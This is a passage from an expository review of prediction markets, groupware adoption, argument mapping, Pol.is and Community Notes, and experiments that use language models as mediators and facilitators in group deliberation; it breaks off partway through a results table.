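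The Pentagon cancelled the market the day after announcing it, before any trading began, so it has no record of accuracy. Most of its questions would have been about topics such as economic growth and political stability, but the designers had given their opponents the hardest examples to defend.

### The intelligence agencies' own market

Seven years later, US intelligence agencies started a prediction market on a classified network. It used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts.

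Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the market with the agencies' written reports. Because reports use phrases such as "we cannot rule out", they had five experienced analysts read 41 reports and estimate the probabilities these implied for 99 events. On average, the market's probability was 0.30 away from the outcome and the reports' was 0.42. Traders had more recent news than the analysts who wrote the reports, but this doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the market's lead was largest on questions posted soon after a report came out and had almost disappeared on those posted more than 50 days later. Neither source was well calibrated. For example, only four of the 15 events with a market probability of about 70 per cent happened.

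The five readers had also given their own forecasts, before and after reading each report. When Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, scored these, the market looked much less impressive:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view, before the report | 0.194 |
| Probability that readers inferred from the report | 0.252 |
| Readers' own view, after the report | 0.150 |

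Working alone, the readers did about as well as a market with thousands of members. After reading the reports they may have done better, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.09). Mandel argued that the inferred probabilities partly reflected the readers' own beliefs, so the study had not measured the reports fairly. He is right that the study cannot show that crowds beat expert teams. But policymakers also have to guess what "we cannot rule out" means. On 22 of the 83 questions that more than one reader answered, the readers' interpretations differed by at least 50 percentage points. The reports evidently contained useful information, but their wording did not convey it as a forecast.

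Hardly anyone used the market, whatever its accuracy. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports cited it. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, took charge of the market and then handed it back to IARPA, which had helped launch it. IARPA's leaders said running a permanent system was not their job, and funding ended in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 officials who knew about the agencies' forecasting projects. Sixty per cent mentioned bureaucratic obstacles, such as analysts having no career reason to use the forecasts. Fifty-six per cent mentioned a lack of interest in numerical probabilities, and 48 per cent said people did not know how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8 per cent blamed software that was hard to use or methods that were hard to understand. The researchers found these officials mainly through contacts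 in the forecasting world, and officials found this way may be quicker to blame the bureaucracy than the tool. In June 2022, Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen reported in *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* that the Council would try again with a new platform.

### Polymarket and Kalshi

Public exchanges have since grown far larger than the Iowa Electronic Markets. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, approved Kalshi in 2020. Polymarket takes bets in cryptocurrency, and its chief executive has called it "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now".

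Good Judgment disputes Polymarket's claim to be the most accurate. In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Karvetski compared Good Judgment's superforecasters with Polymarket on 25 interest-rate decisions by four central banks. The superforecasters had a better Brier score, averaged by meeting, of 0.102 against Polymarket's 0.126. Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which sells these forecasts, and he gives no margin of error. He also reports that the superforecasters did better on 76 per cent of days, but the 1,756 daily forecasts come from only 25 meetings and are far from independent.

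Aaron Brown, an outsider, checked the comparison in a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives republished in 2026. He calculated that someone who used the superforecasts to place 6,393 one-dollar bets on Polymarket would have made $477. But he also found that a mixture of 60 per cent superforecast and 40 per cent market price beat either alone. He chose those weights after seeing the results, so the mixture could not have done worse than its parts. Still, if prices had added nothing, their best weight would have been close to zero.

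Brown also described a Federal Reserve paper on Kalshi, which is independent and better evidence than either company's claims. Kalshi's prices were about as accurate as a New York Fed survey and Bloomberg's consensus of economists, and they beat the Bloomberg consensus in forecasting consumer prices. Kalshi's prices also update throughout the day and show how likely traders think extreme outcomes are, which an average of forecasts cannot.

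Hypermind, a smaller rival of Polymarket and Kalshi, says it is as accurate as both. Its founder's report, *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), covers 1,141 of its markets over 12 years and finds an average calibration error of under one percentage point. Good calibration alone is weak evidence of accuracy, though, because a forecaster who always gives the base rate is also well calibrated.

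Large trading volumes don't prove that a market produces useful information either. By late 2025, sport made up most of the trading on Kalshi, so the exchange's overall accuracy may be a poor guide to the accuracy of its forecasts of inflation or war. Some volume is also fake, because people trade with themselves or with partners to make a market look busy, often hoping for a reward from the exchange. Sirolly and colleagues at Columbia University estimated in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (2025) that this practice, known as wash trading, accounted for about a quarter of Polymarket's volume over three years.

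Insider trading is a harder problem, because it can make prices more accurate. In January 2026, someone made more than $400,000 on Polymarket by betting on the fall of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, shortly before US forces captured him. If the bettor had inside knowledge, the bets made the price a better forecast, but Maduro could also have taken the price as a warning. Ordinary traders may also leave if they expect to lose to insiders.

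*SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share trading, was monitoring prediction markets for insider trading and fraud. Contracts on company earnings are an obvious worry because an employee who may not trade the company's shares could bet on its results instead. Several states have also tried to stop sports contracts, which they consider unlicensed gambling.

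### How long a false price lasts

Someone who wants a candidate to look like a winner could buy that candidate's contracts to raise their price. According to the University of Iowa's *New study looks at why it's difficult to manipulate prices*, Joyce Berg and Thomas Rietz say that arbitrage undoes such attempts on the Iowa markets. Suppose that contracts on two candidates cost 50 cents each and a manipulator pushes one up to 60. Anyone can then buy a pair from the exchange for $1, sell the two contracts for $1.10 and keep the 10 cents. These sales push prices down until they add up to $1 again.

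However, arbitrage alone doesn't restore the right price. The pair could settle at 55 and 45 cents, and a manipulator who buys one contract while selling the other leaves no gap to exploit. Other traders then have to notice that the price is wrong and bet against it. Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argue that manipulators can even make a market more accurate, because the easy profits give others a reason to become informed.

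Experiments on manipulation have had different results in different markets. Hanson, Oprea and David Porter found that manipulators did not make prices less accurate in a laboratory market. In a later experiment by Lian Jian and Rahul Sami, the effect of manipulation depended on how closely the traders' private information was related. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf placed large random bets in a real market, on the Iowa market's 2000 election contracts. Prices moved at first but soon returned close to their earlier levels.

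Small markets recover from manipulation much more slowly. In *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi randomly pushed prices up or down in 817 markets on Manifold, a play-money site. The effects faded but were still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders, more trading and an outside source of probabilities were harder to manipulate. A company's internal market usually has none of these advantages, and its traders may care a great deal about what management believes.

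A large one-sided bet can reflect private information rather than manipulation. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a French trader bet tens of millions of dollars on Donald Trump through several Polymarket accounts, and many observers suspected him of trying to influence the race. He had paid for private polls, and he won his bets.

### Judging a market without an experiment

Researchers can check without random assignment whether events priced at 70 per cent happen 70 per cent of the time, and which of two forecasts of the same events was closer. The records show that market prices are often reasonably calibrated and that they are more accurate than weak benchmarks such as raw polls. But superforecasters and Polymarket traders differ in skill, incentives and method, and without random assignment like the Good Judgment Project's, comparing their scores cannot show which of these explains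 a difference in accuracy.

It is even harder to show that a market improved an organisation's results. Google filled its vacant post after employees had bet that it wouldn't, but management might have changed its plans anyway after six failures. Cowgill and Zitzewitz hoped to test for an effect by randomly choosing which of Google's goals would have a market, but gave up because Google had too few suitable goals. Suppose that a company has 200 goals, normally meets 65 per cent of them and creates markets for a random half. For the company to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a benefit, the markets would have to raise the success rate for their half to about 82 per cent, which is far more than could be expected from showing employees a market price.

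## Why organisations kept or dropped groupware, argument maps and civic platforms

Several companies closed prediction markets that had forecast well, so accuracy alone doesn't keep a tool in use. Developers of other groupware had learned this in the 1980s.

### Who does the work and who benefits

*Why CSCW Applications Fail* (Grudin, 1988) examined software for computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW) that was expensive to develop and had disappointed nearly everyone. Its simplest example was automatic meeting scheduling. A manager lists the people she wants to meet, and the program finds a time when all their electronic calendars are free and books it.

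Automatic meeting scheduling works only if everyone invited keeps an electronic calendar. In the company that Grudin took his data from, secretaries kept managers' calendars, but only about one in four ordinary employees kept one. If someone didn't, their week appeared empty, and the program could book a time when they were busy. If a manager invites four subordinates, each with an independent 25 per cent chance of keeping a calendar, the chance that all four do is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4 per cent. Even if three-quarters of employees keep calendars, it is only about 32 per cent.

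The manager would benefit from the feature, but her subordinates would have to maintain calendars they had no other use for. Grudin thought this mismatch went unnoticed because managers also decided which software to develop and could easily imagine the benefit to people like themselves. Testing didn't reveal the problem either. Testers can learn in an hour in a laboratory whether one person can use a spreadsheet, but they need weeks to observe a group's motives and politics.

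He expected the same trouble with software for group decisions. Such software mainly helps the person responsible for the decision, while the others may have to learn a new system, record information they would rather keep private, and give up lobbying behind the scenes.

People who are forced to use such a system can also make it useless. In one company, an employee who reported a priority problem in the project management software began receiving automatic requests for progress reports that would be forwarded to the chief executive. Employees soon stopped reporting problems. When the software detected that they had stopped using it and alerted the administrator, they wrote programs that opened files and changed the dates. The company eventually withdrew the system.

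### How shared calendars recovered

Shared calendars succeeded even though each person was free to ignore them. Grudin had earlier doubted that groupware could succeed under that condition. In *Discretionary Adoption of Group Support Software*, Palen and Grudin studied Microsoft and Sun Microsystems in the mid-1990s through 17 interviews and a survey sent to about 3,000 people at each company. They estimated that at least 75 per cent of employees used the shared calendar, though senior management had not ordered them to.

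By then, each company had one network that reached everyone, and the calendars had features that helped their owners. Of Microsoft's developers, 93 per cent considered automatic reminders important. Once people kept calendars for their own benefit, colleagues could use them to arrange meetings without creating extra work for the owner. Invitations arrived by email, which also showed non-users what the calendar could do, and 74 per cent of Microsoft's respondents said these messages had influenced their decision to start using it.

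Calendar use was not entirely voluntary. At Microsoft, the calendar was the only way to book a conference room, and at both Microsoft and Sun, at least half of respondents felt some pressure from colleagues to use it. One assistant at Sun told the only non-user he knew that everyone else on the team was free at a certain time, but that he couldn't tell whether the non-user was even in the office.

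Default settings largely determined how much of their calendars people shared. Sun's calendar let colleagues read every entry unless the owner locked it, while Microsoft's showed only whether someone was free or busy. Just over 80 per cent of users at each company kept the default. Sun's employees could therefore use the calendar to work out where colleagues were and which appointments they could move, while Microsoft's had to propose a time without knowing whether it would suit.

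Palen and Grudin chose these companies because they had heard that staff there used the calendars heavily. Both companies had also developed the software themselves. The study is good evidence that groupware can spread without an order from management, but it can't show how often this happens.

### Lotus Notes and the price of sharing

Adding a calendar entry takes only a few seconds, but sharing expertise can lose someone a promotion. Wanda Orlikowski of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) saw this risk at a large consulting firm she called Alpha, which had bought Lotus Notes for all its consultants. Notes combined email with shared databases and discussion forums, and Alpha's leaders wanted staff to use it to share what they knew across offices. *Learning from Notes* (Orlikowski, 1992) draws on 91 interviews to describe the five months around the software's arrival in one office.

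The firm's head of information technology wanted to "blast Notes through our organization" without pilots or lengthy evaluation, trusting that people would find new ways of working once they had it. Many consultants had little idea what Notes was, and one asked whether it was a new version of Lotus's 1-2-3 spreadsheet. The training covered which buttons to press but not how a group might use Notes together, so people treated it as a personal tool.

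Better training would not have solved a bigger problem, which was that Alpha's consultants had little incentive to share their work on Notes. Alpha judged them by the hours they billed to clients, and nobody knew which client should pay for time spent on Notes. Consultants below the top rank also competed for a few promotions, and those who missed out had to leave. One was building a speciality to make himself stand out and expected someone else to get the credit if he shared it. Others feared that a colleague in another city would rely on something they had written and blame them if it was wrong.

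Alpha's principals and technical staff had less to fear. The principals had already reached the top rank and were more willing to take a long-term view of Notes. The technical staff, who didn't bill clients or compete under the same rules, used it to exchange solutions to technical problems. This comparison within one firm supports Orlikowski's explanation, although technical staff would probably have found the software easier anyway. The consultants also took up email enthusiastically, so they were not simply afraid of computers. Orlikowski warned that her findings covered only the first months and might change.

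The same software succeeded in a customer support department that Orlikowski described in *Evolving with Notes*. Over the two years after introducing it, the department changed how it divided work and used knowledge. Support staff see the same faults repeatedly, so a record of how someone fixed one is likely to save work for its readers, and often for the person who wrote it.

### Electronic meeting rooms at IBM and Boeing

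The most impressive claims for groupware came from the meeting rooms that grew out of the University of Arizona's work. In field studies from the late 1980s and early 1990s, IBM reported that its rooms cut groups' working hours by more than half. Boeing reported labour savings of about 70 per cent and said projects finished in about a tenth of the usual time.

These figures compare the hours groups spent with estimates of how long the same work would have taken in ordinary meetings. If a project would have taken 100 hours but its manager guessed 140, a group that finished in 70 would report a saving of 50 per cent when the true saving was 30 per cent. Managers who had chosen to use the room may have tended to guess high. Groups with suitable tasks were also more likely to book the room.

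Laboratory studies of similar software consistently found that it made meetings longer, but it could still have saved companies time overall. The experiments mostly involved small groups of students doing a single short task, while a company might use one long session with 15 people at keyboards to replace weeks of separate meetings. To save time this way, the company needs someone who can plan the session well.

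Robert Briggs, Gert-Jan de Vreede and Jay Nunamaker, who had all worked on groupware, argued in 2003 that companies found it hard to keep skilled facilitators. The job required someone who understood both the software and people, and such employees tended to be promoted to other work. Once they left, their colleagues often stopped using the groupware room. The rooms also needed a senior sponsor to defend their budget, because they were expensive to run and the savings were spread over many departments. The researchers proposed packaging a facilitator's techniques as short, repeatable scripts, so that ordinary staff could run one kind of meeting well without becoming experts.

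### Argument maps at work

Rittel and Kunz designed the issue-based information system, or IBIS, for what Rittel called wicked problems. People disagree about how to define such a problem and cannot tell when they have finished solving it, and its solutions are better or worse rather than right or wrong. In the 1980s, Jeff Conklin and Michael Begeman turned IBIS into gIBIS, a program that let a team map issues, positions and arguments on screen and link the map to other documents.

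The best evidence that argument mapping is worth the effort comes from a trial on a large commercial software project. Buckingham Shum (1996), in *Negotiating the Construction of Organisational Memory Using Hypermedia Argument Spaces*, called it the only case in which anyone had yet put a financial value on the benefits. The team first recorded its arguments as indented text. When people converted the text into diagrams, they discovered eleven design flaws. Finding them saved an estimated three to six times as much time as the conversion took.

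That ratio leaves out the work of recording the arguments, which was probably greater than the work it counts. The conversion also made someone reread the whole design carefully, and a careful review without diagrams might have caught some of the same flaws. Still, the project's own developers benefited from finding eleven flaws before they reached customers. That was unusual for a method meant mainly to help whoever maintained the software years later.

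To see what the method asks of people, imagine that someone in a meeting says, "Let's meet online, since half of us are abroad." Buckingham Shum identified four mental tasks in putting a remark like this on a map:

| Task | What the person has to do |
|---|---|
| Unbundling | Separate the proposal (meet online) from the reason (half are abroad) |
| Classification | Decide that the first is a position and the second an argument |
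| Naming | Write a short label for each that will make sense in three months |
| Structuring | Find or create the issue they belong to, such as "How should we meet?" |

The speaker has to do all this while the conversation moves on. There was evidence that the discipline helped with wicked problems by getting people past circular arguments, but it slowed them down needlessly on simpler ones. Developers of such tools came to similar conclusions. *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (1991) reports "fundamental obstacles" to documenting the reasons for a design and using them later.

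Frank Shipman and Catherine Marshall made the most general case against these tools in *Formality Considered Harmful* (1999), drawing partly on systems they had helped to build. Formalising a thought takes effort that people would rather spend on the task. Much of what they know is tacit, so they can't easily put it into labelled boxes. They may also not yet know how their ideas fit together, and a structure chosen too early is hard to undo. A structure that suits one person or purpose may not suit another. Shipman and Marshall suggested letting people write freely and add structure later, with software proposing some of it.

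This objection applies most strongly when a tool requires everyone to formalise everything as they go. It applies less to students practising argument mapping, who learn through the effort, and less when one trained person draws the map for everyone else. Conklin developed the latter approach as dialogue mapping, in which a facilitator listens, draws the map on a shared screen and checks with the speakers that it is right. People benefit at once because they can see that the group has recorded their point. Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues (2005) made immediate benefit a rule for their own mapping software, Compendium. They argued in *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale* that nobody will enter good records just to help an unknown person at some unknown time.

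Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, reported from one of Conklin's workshops that dialogue mapping slows a meeting down and that participants may find the facilitator disruptive. Mapping also makes the group depend on a specialist, as the electronic meeting rooms did. QuestMap, released in 1993 as a commercial successor to gIBIS, had a few committed users but did not survive in the market.

An organisation may also dislike what an argument map reveals. Buckingham Shum warned that where staff and managers distrust each other, people might refuse to record who made a decision and why, in case the decision goes wrong. Powerful members may object that a map gives everyone's arguments equal standing.

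Public debates pose a further difficulty because participants are volunteers who may use the tool only once. In New Zealand, researchers worked with scientists and environmental activists to map the issues in the dispute over genetic engineering. The researchers and participants reported that the process reduced conflict, weakened stereotypes and produced policy options that everyone in the room could accept. But the researchers were evaluating their own method, and without a comparison group they couldn't separate the effect of the map from that of a well-run meeting between opponents. Neither this case nor the Deliberatorium study shows that officials would keep using a map once the researchers had left.

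### Pol.is and vTaiwan

Other designers had the software structure the discussion. Pol.is is an online consultation tool that a small company in Seattle began developing in 2012. Participants write short statements about a topic and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They can't reply to each other, so nobody can dominate a thread and trolls have little opportunity to disrupt the discussion. Voting takes a few seconds, and people can stop whenever they like.

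The votes form a large table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. The software compresses the table into two dimensions, so that people who vote alike appear close together on a map, and then divides them into a few opinion groups. It shows which statements set each group apart and which ones win support in all of them. To find the second kind, it estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares:

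Score = product over all groups of (agree votes + 1) / (votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from producing an estimate of 0 or 100 per cent. Suppose that one group has 80 members and the other 20, and everyone votes on two statements:

| Statement | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Total agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 76 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 78 per cent | 0.13 |
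| Second | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70 per cent | 0.47 |

The first statement would win an ordinary vote, but the second scores much higher because both groups support it. This gives participants a reason to write statements their opponents can accept. However, anyone can take part, so the groups reflect the people who took part, not the wider population. A vague statement can also win wide agreement without settling anything.

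Pol.is became famous through vTaiwan, a Taiwanese consultation process. Volunteers from the civic technology community g0v started vTaiwan in late 2014 at the request of a government minister, Jaclyn Tsai. Its best-known case was the dispute over Uber in 2015. Participants on Pol.is first split into camps for and against the company, but as they added statements, they found points that nearly everyone supported. One was that the government should use the occasion to improve ordinary taxis. The organisers took these points to a live-streamed meeting with officials, taxi drivers and Uber. The government then wrote rules that let taxis work through apps, subject to registration, insurance and taxes.

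The process clearly gave officials an agenda that both camps could accept. Its effect on the final rules is less certain, because a transport ministry would probably have wanted registration and insurance anyway. The rules didn't end the dispute. Uber suspended its service in early 2017 over heavy fines, then returned a couple of months later by working with licensed car-hire firms.

vTaiwan's organisers said that they had dealt with 26 issues by 2018 and that about 80 per cent had led to government action. That figure doesn't show how often the government did something it would not otherwise have done. Ministries decided which issues to bring and had no duty to follow the result. Jason Hsu, an opposition legislator who had supported the process, called it a tiger without teeth.

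vTaiwan's influence faded mostly for political and organisational reasons that had little to do with the software. Tsai left office in 2016, so vTaiwan lost its sponsor. Audrey Tang, one of its leading volunteers, joined the government that year and put much of her effort into Join, an official platform where the responsible ministry must respond to any petition with 5,000 signatures. Once officials had their own platform, they had little reason to take difficult issues to vTaiwan, which they did not control. The remaining volunteers did a lot of work that was less and less likely to affect a law. Join has lasted, with a weaker method for finding agreement than Pol.is but a firmer place in government.

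Washington, D.C., has since used DELiberationIO, a newer platform developed by researchers at MIT and Stanford, to consult residents about the city's use of AI. Its adoption shows official interest, but as with vTaiwan, the harder test is whether officials use the platform again for decisions they find awkward.

### Community Notes

Community Notes, on the social network X, applies a similar idea to facts. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The program, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch, predicts each rating as

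rating = μ + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Here μ is the average rating. The software estimates the other terms from the ratings alone, without asking raters about their politics. It attributes as much of a note's support as it can to shared viewpoint and counts only the rest as helpfulness.

Suppose that ratings run from 0 to 1 and average 0.5, and that raters fall into two equal camps with viewpoints +1 and −1. If everyone in one camp rates a note 1 and everyone in the other rates it 0, a note viewpoint of 0.5 explains all the ratings, so the note's helpfulness is zero. If both camps rate another note 0.95 on average, viewpoint explains nothing and the note's helpfulness is 0.45, which is above the usual publication threshold of 0.40. The real calculation also shrinks its estimates when there are few ratings.

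The notes that pass are usually accurate. In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Matthew Allen, John Ayers and colleagues checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97.5 per cent of them entirely accurate. Vaccines are a favourable topic because raters have good sources to check.

Notes also slow the spread of the posts they correct. Isaac Slaughter, Martin Saveski and colleagues compared posts that received a note with similar posts that didn't, and reported in 2025 that a note cut later reposts by 46 per cent and likes by 44 per cent. But over the whole life of a post, reposts fell by only about 12 per cent, because most of the viewing and sharing happened before the note appeared. Notes appear late partly because the rule that makes them trustworthy requires ratings from both sides.

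The rule also keeps most notes from appearing. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas analysed about 1.76 million notes written up to March 2025 and found that more than 90 per cent never reached the public. Many probably deserved to fail, but some accurate notes fail because one camp dislikes their content. This is most likely to happen on the topics where false claims do the most harm. Writing notes that nobody sees is also discouraging, and the number submitted fell by about half between January and May 2025.

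AI can reduce the work of writing notes. In July 2025, X began letting outside developers' AI programs submit notes, which appear only if human raters from different camps find them helpful. If there are too few raters, more notes will not help much, and many mediocre ones could wear the raters out, but better notes might help. In *Supernotes* (2025), Soham De, Michiel Bakker and colleagues had a language model combine several existing notes on a post into new versions, then used simulated raters to choose the version most likely to appeal across camps. People preferred the result to the best existing note about 75 per cent of the time. However, they were rating notes in an experiment, and a note that pleases more people isn't necessarily more accurate.

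### What the surviving tools have in common

The tools that lasted took little effort to use or benefited their users immediately. Email does both, and *Groupware and Social Dynamics* observed that few other groupware products had been as successful. Calendars spread after they became useful to their owners, whereas a consultant at Alpha who shared a good idea could expect to be worse off for it. Voting on a Pol.is statement takes less effort than classifying an argument, but vTaiwan, which used Pol.is, still declined after its sponsor left. A tool for public decisions also needs an institution that must respond to the results. Tools that depended on one enthusiast, whether a facilitator, a minister or an unpaid volunteer, often declined when that person moved on.

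These conclusions come mostly from case studies, which are a biased sample. Researchers seek out places where a tool has succeeded, as Palen and Grudin did, and developers write up their best customers. Conklin's company, for example, published the history of one site's continuous use of QuestMap. CogNexus' *Dedicated to Building Shared Understanding of Wicked Problems* reported that this use had lasted nine years and was continuing. Few people write about offices that stopped using the program after a month.

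Suppose that 100 organisations try a tool and five keep it. All five had a skilled facilitator, but so did 60 of the 95 that dropped it. Only 8 per cent of the 65 organisations with a facilitator therefore kept the tool. A facilitator might still be necessary, but anyone who studied only the five would greatly overestimate how much hiring one helps. Avoiding this mistake requires a list of everyone who started using a tool, made before anyone knows who will keep it.

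## Experiments with AI as mediator, facilitator and reflection partner

Companies gave up electronic meeting rooms partly because they could not keep the facilitators who ran them. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) found from an online directory that professional facilitators in the United States typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day. A language model can do some of this work for very little money. AI forecasters and Delphi panels of language models produce answers themselves, but AI mediators and facilitators are supposed to help people find their own.

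### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, October 2024) describes Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which works like a mediator who hears each side in private and then proposes something everyone might accept. Google DeepMind named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree.

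About five people receive a question, such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. Each privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it. One language model drafts a batch of possible group statements. A second model predicts, from each person's paragraph, how that person would rank the drafts. The software then combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, an election rule that compares drafts two at a time. Here is a made-up example with three drafts:

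| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | A | B | C |
| Two people | C | B | A |
| One person | B | A | C |

Draft B wins because three of the five people prefer it to A and three prefer it to C, even though only one ranks it first. But if three had ranked A first, A would have won however much the other two disliked it.

The group members then rank the leading drafts themselves. They privately criticise the winner, the models write new drafts that take the criticisms into account, and the members rank those too. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

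The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six, each with one member randomly chosen to mediate. The mediators earned a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Groups preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead over mediators who were amateurs and had no criticisms to work from. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

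After the round of criticism, participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. They may have liked it more simply because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some revised drafts came from a version of the machine that never saw the criticisms. Groups still ranked the drafts that used the criticisms higher.

Groups were also less divided afterwards. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of members on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group split 4–1 scores 60 and one split 3–2 scores 20. In the main experiments, with 1,692 people, average agreement rose by about 8 points. In a group of five, one person switching from the smaller side to the larger adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five groups.

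When 372 other people read and rated each other's opinions without any mediation, agreement did not change, so just learning what others think doesn't explain the effect. But groups seemed to converge in much the same way when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the effect may have come from having a good compromise statement, regardless of who wrote it.

The researchers finally ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population, in three weekly one-hour sessions. Unlike a deliberative poll, the assembly had no experts. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and the share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinions on Brexit did not change. There was no control group, but participants gave their two answers so close together that outside news can hardly explain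 the changes.

### Agreement without conversation

Participants in these experiments never talked to each other. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argued that the design overrates agreement, confines participation to a private space, and reduces people to producing and evaluating opinions. On this view, the machine takes over the part of deliberation that citizens should do themselves.

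A related problem is that people can endorse a false statement. The machine doesn't check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledged that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. If all five members of a group wrongly believe that crime is rising, a statement containing that error will win easily.

Some of the same researchers responded to such concerns in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They argued that people may be franker when nobody else can see or judge what they write, but conceded that private mediation does little to build trust and empathy. They wrote that it is still an open question whether a policy needs that trust in order to survive once it takes effect.

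They also said that the original design had deliberately left out the quality of information. They suggested improving it by giving participants an AI adviser with vetted sources, or by letting them attach notes to each other's claims, as on Community Notes. A human facilitator could also edit a statement drafted by the machine. These are sensible answers to the critics, but nobody has yet tested them with the machine. An adviser would also give a lot of influence to whoever chose its sources, a problem that briefing materials also create in deliberative polls.

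The reply also considers groups much larger than the experiments' maximum of five people. Tessler and colleagues warned that a statement meant to please a thousand people might be short and bland. They propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten and finding common ground at each table, then among the tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. Residents could check the statements at every level.

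As with electoral districts, a minority view could win if each stage worked like a majority vote. Support from six residents at each of six tables in each of six clusters would be enough, which is only 216 people out of 1,000. Seating people at random would make such an extreme result very unlikely, and the machine looks for compromises instead of counting votes. Comparing the final statement with a poll of all the residents would still be worthwhile.

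### Facilitators in live discussions

Other systems let people talk and try to improve the conversation. Stanford's automated moderator handles the mechanical parts of running a video discussion. Participants queue to speak for a limited time, while the software encourages quiet members to join in and moves the group through its agenda. This lets Fishkin and his colleagues hold deliberative polls without finding a human moderator for every small group. Comparing participants with people who didn't deliberate can show that an automated event changes opinions, but not whether a human moderator would have done better.

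Language models can also respond to what people say. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three decided how to divide a real donation budget of $7,200 among charities. Each group held three five-minute text chats, discussing three charities in each. The more closely members agreed afterwards, the more their group's choices counted in the final payout.

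One study of 204 people compared facilitators from three AI companies. The other study, of 675 people, compared having no facilitator with having one of two versions of Google's Gemini. The first version mainly summarised the discussion, while the second looked for problems, such as agreement without reasons, and responded with questions.

Neither version significantly increased agreement, perhaps because the median group already scored 91 out of 100 after the first chat. A five-minute conversation between strangers with no personal stake in the charities is also unlike most disputes that need a mediator.

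The facilitators did affect where the money went. Participants gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. With three charities sharing a budget, 5.5 points is about a sixth of an equal share. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but differences this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001), even allowing for the number of comparisons across nine charities and two facilitators. Transcripts suggested that the facilitators influenced the split without favouring any charity. They often repeated a split that one person had proposed, which could anchor everyone to an unusual number.

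Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but the measurements don't support that claim. Members' shares of the conversation were no more equal with a facilitator, and people sent slightly fewer messages, about 14 per chat instead of 15. When participants rated each chat right after it ended, they felt no more heard with a facilitator (4.4 out of 5) than without one (4.5). An organiser who relied on the final preference question would have concluded that the facilitator made the process fairer and missed its effect on the budget.

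An AI can also join in as a critic. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues used a Dutch survey of more than 12,000 people to build profiles of typical citizens. During a group chat about climate policy, their system looked for a profile whose view was missing and argued for that view with evidence. They compared this system with a facilitator that summarised the chat and looked for common ground.

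Fewer people moved further in the direction their group already leaned when the system added missing views than when it sought common ground. But only 16 master's students took part, and every session used one of the two AI systems, so it is unclear whether adding views reduced polarisation or seeking common ground increased it. Adding missing views deserves a larger trial, because a facilitator that looks for agreement in a like-minded group may strengthen the group's shared bias.

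### Do groups choose better?

Two experiments tested AI facilitators on hidden-profile tasks, which have a correct answer. Alsobay and colleagues had 281 groups of five choose a city to host a sporting event. Counting each good point as +1 and each bad point as −1, the best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2 on the full set of facts. But each member saw only some of the facts, and on those the runner-up led by 3 to 1 or 3 to 2.

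Some groups had no help, some saw a message at the start asking them to share what they knew, some had a sixth participant as facilitator, and some had GPT-4o in that role. The human and AI facilitators had the same instructions, to draw everyone out and keep track of pros and cons, and neither had the facts about the cities.

| Condition | Groups in which everyone added a new fact | Groups that chose the best city |
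|---|---|---|
| No help | 39 per cent | 31 per cent |
| Message at the start | 44 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Human facilitator | 47 per cent | 30 per cent |
| AI facilitator | 61 per cent | 23 per cent |

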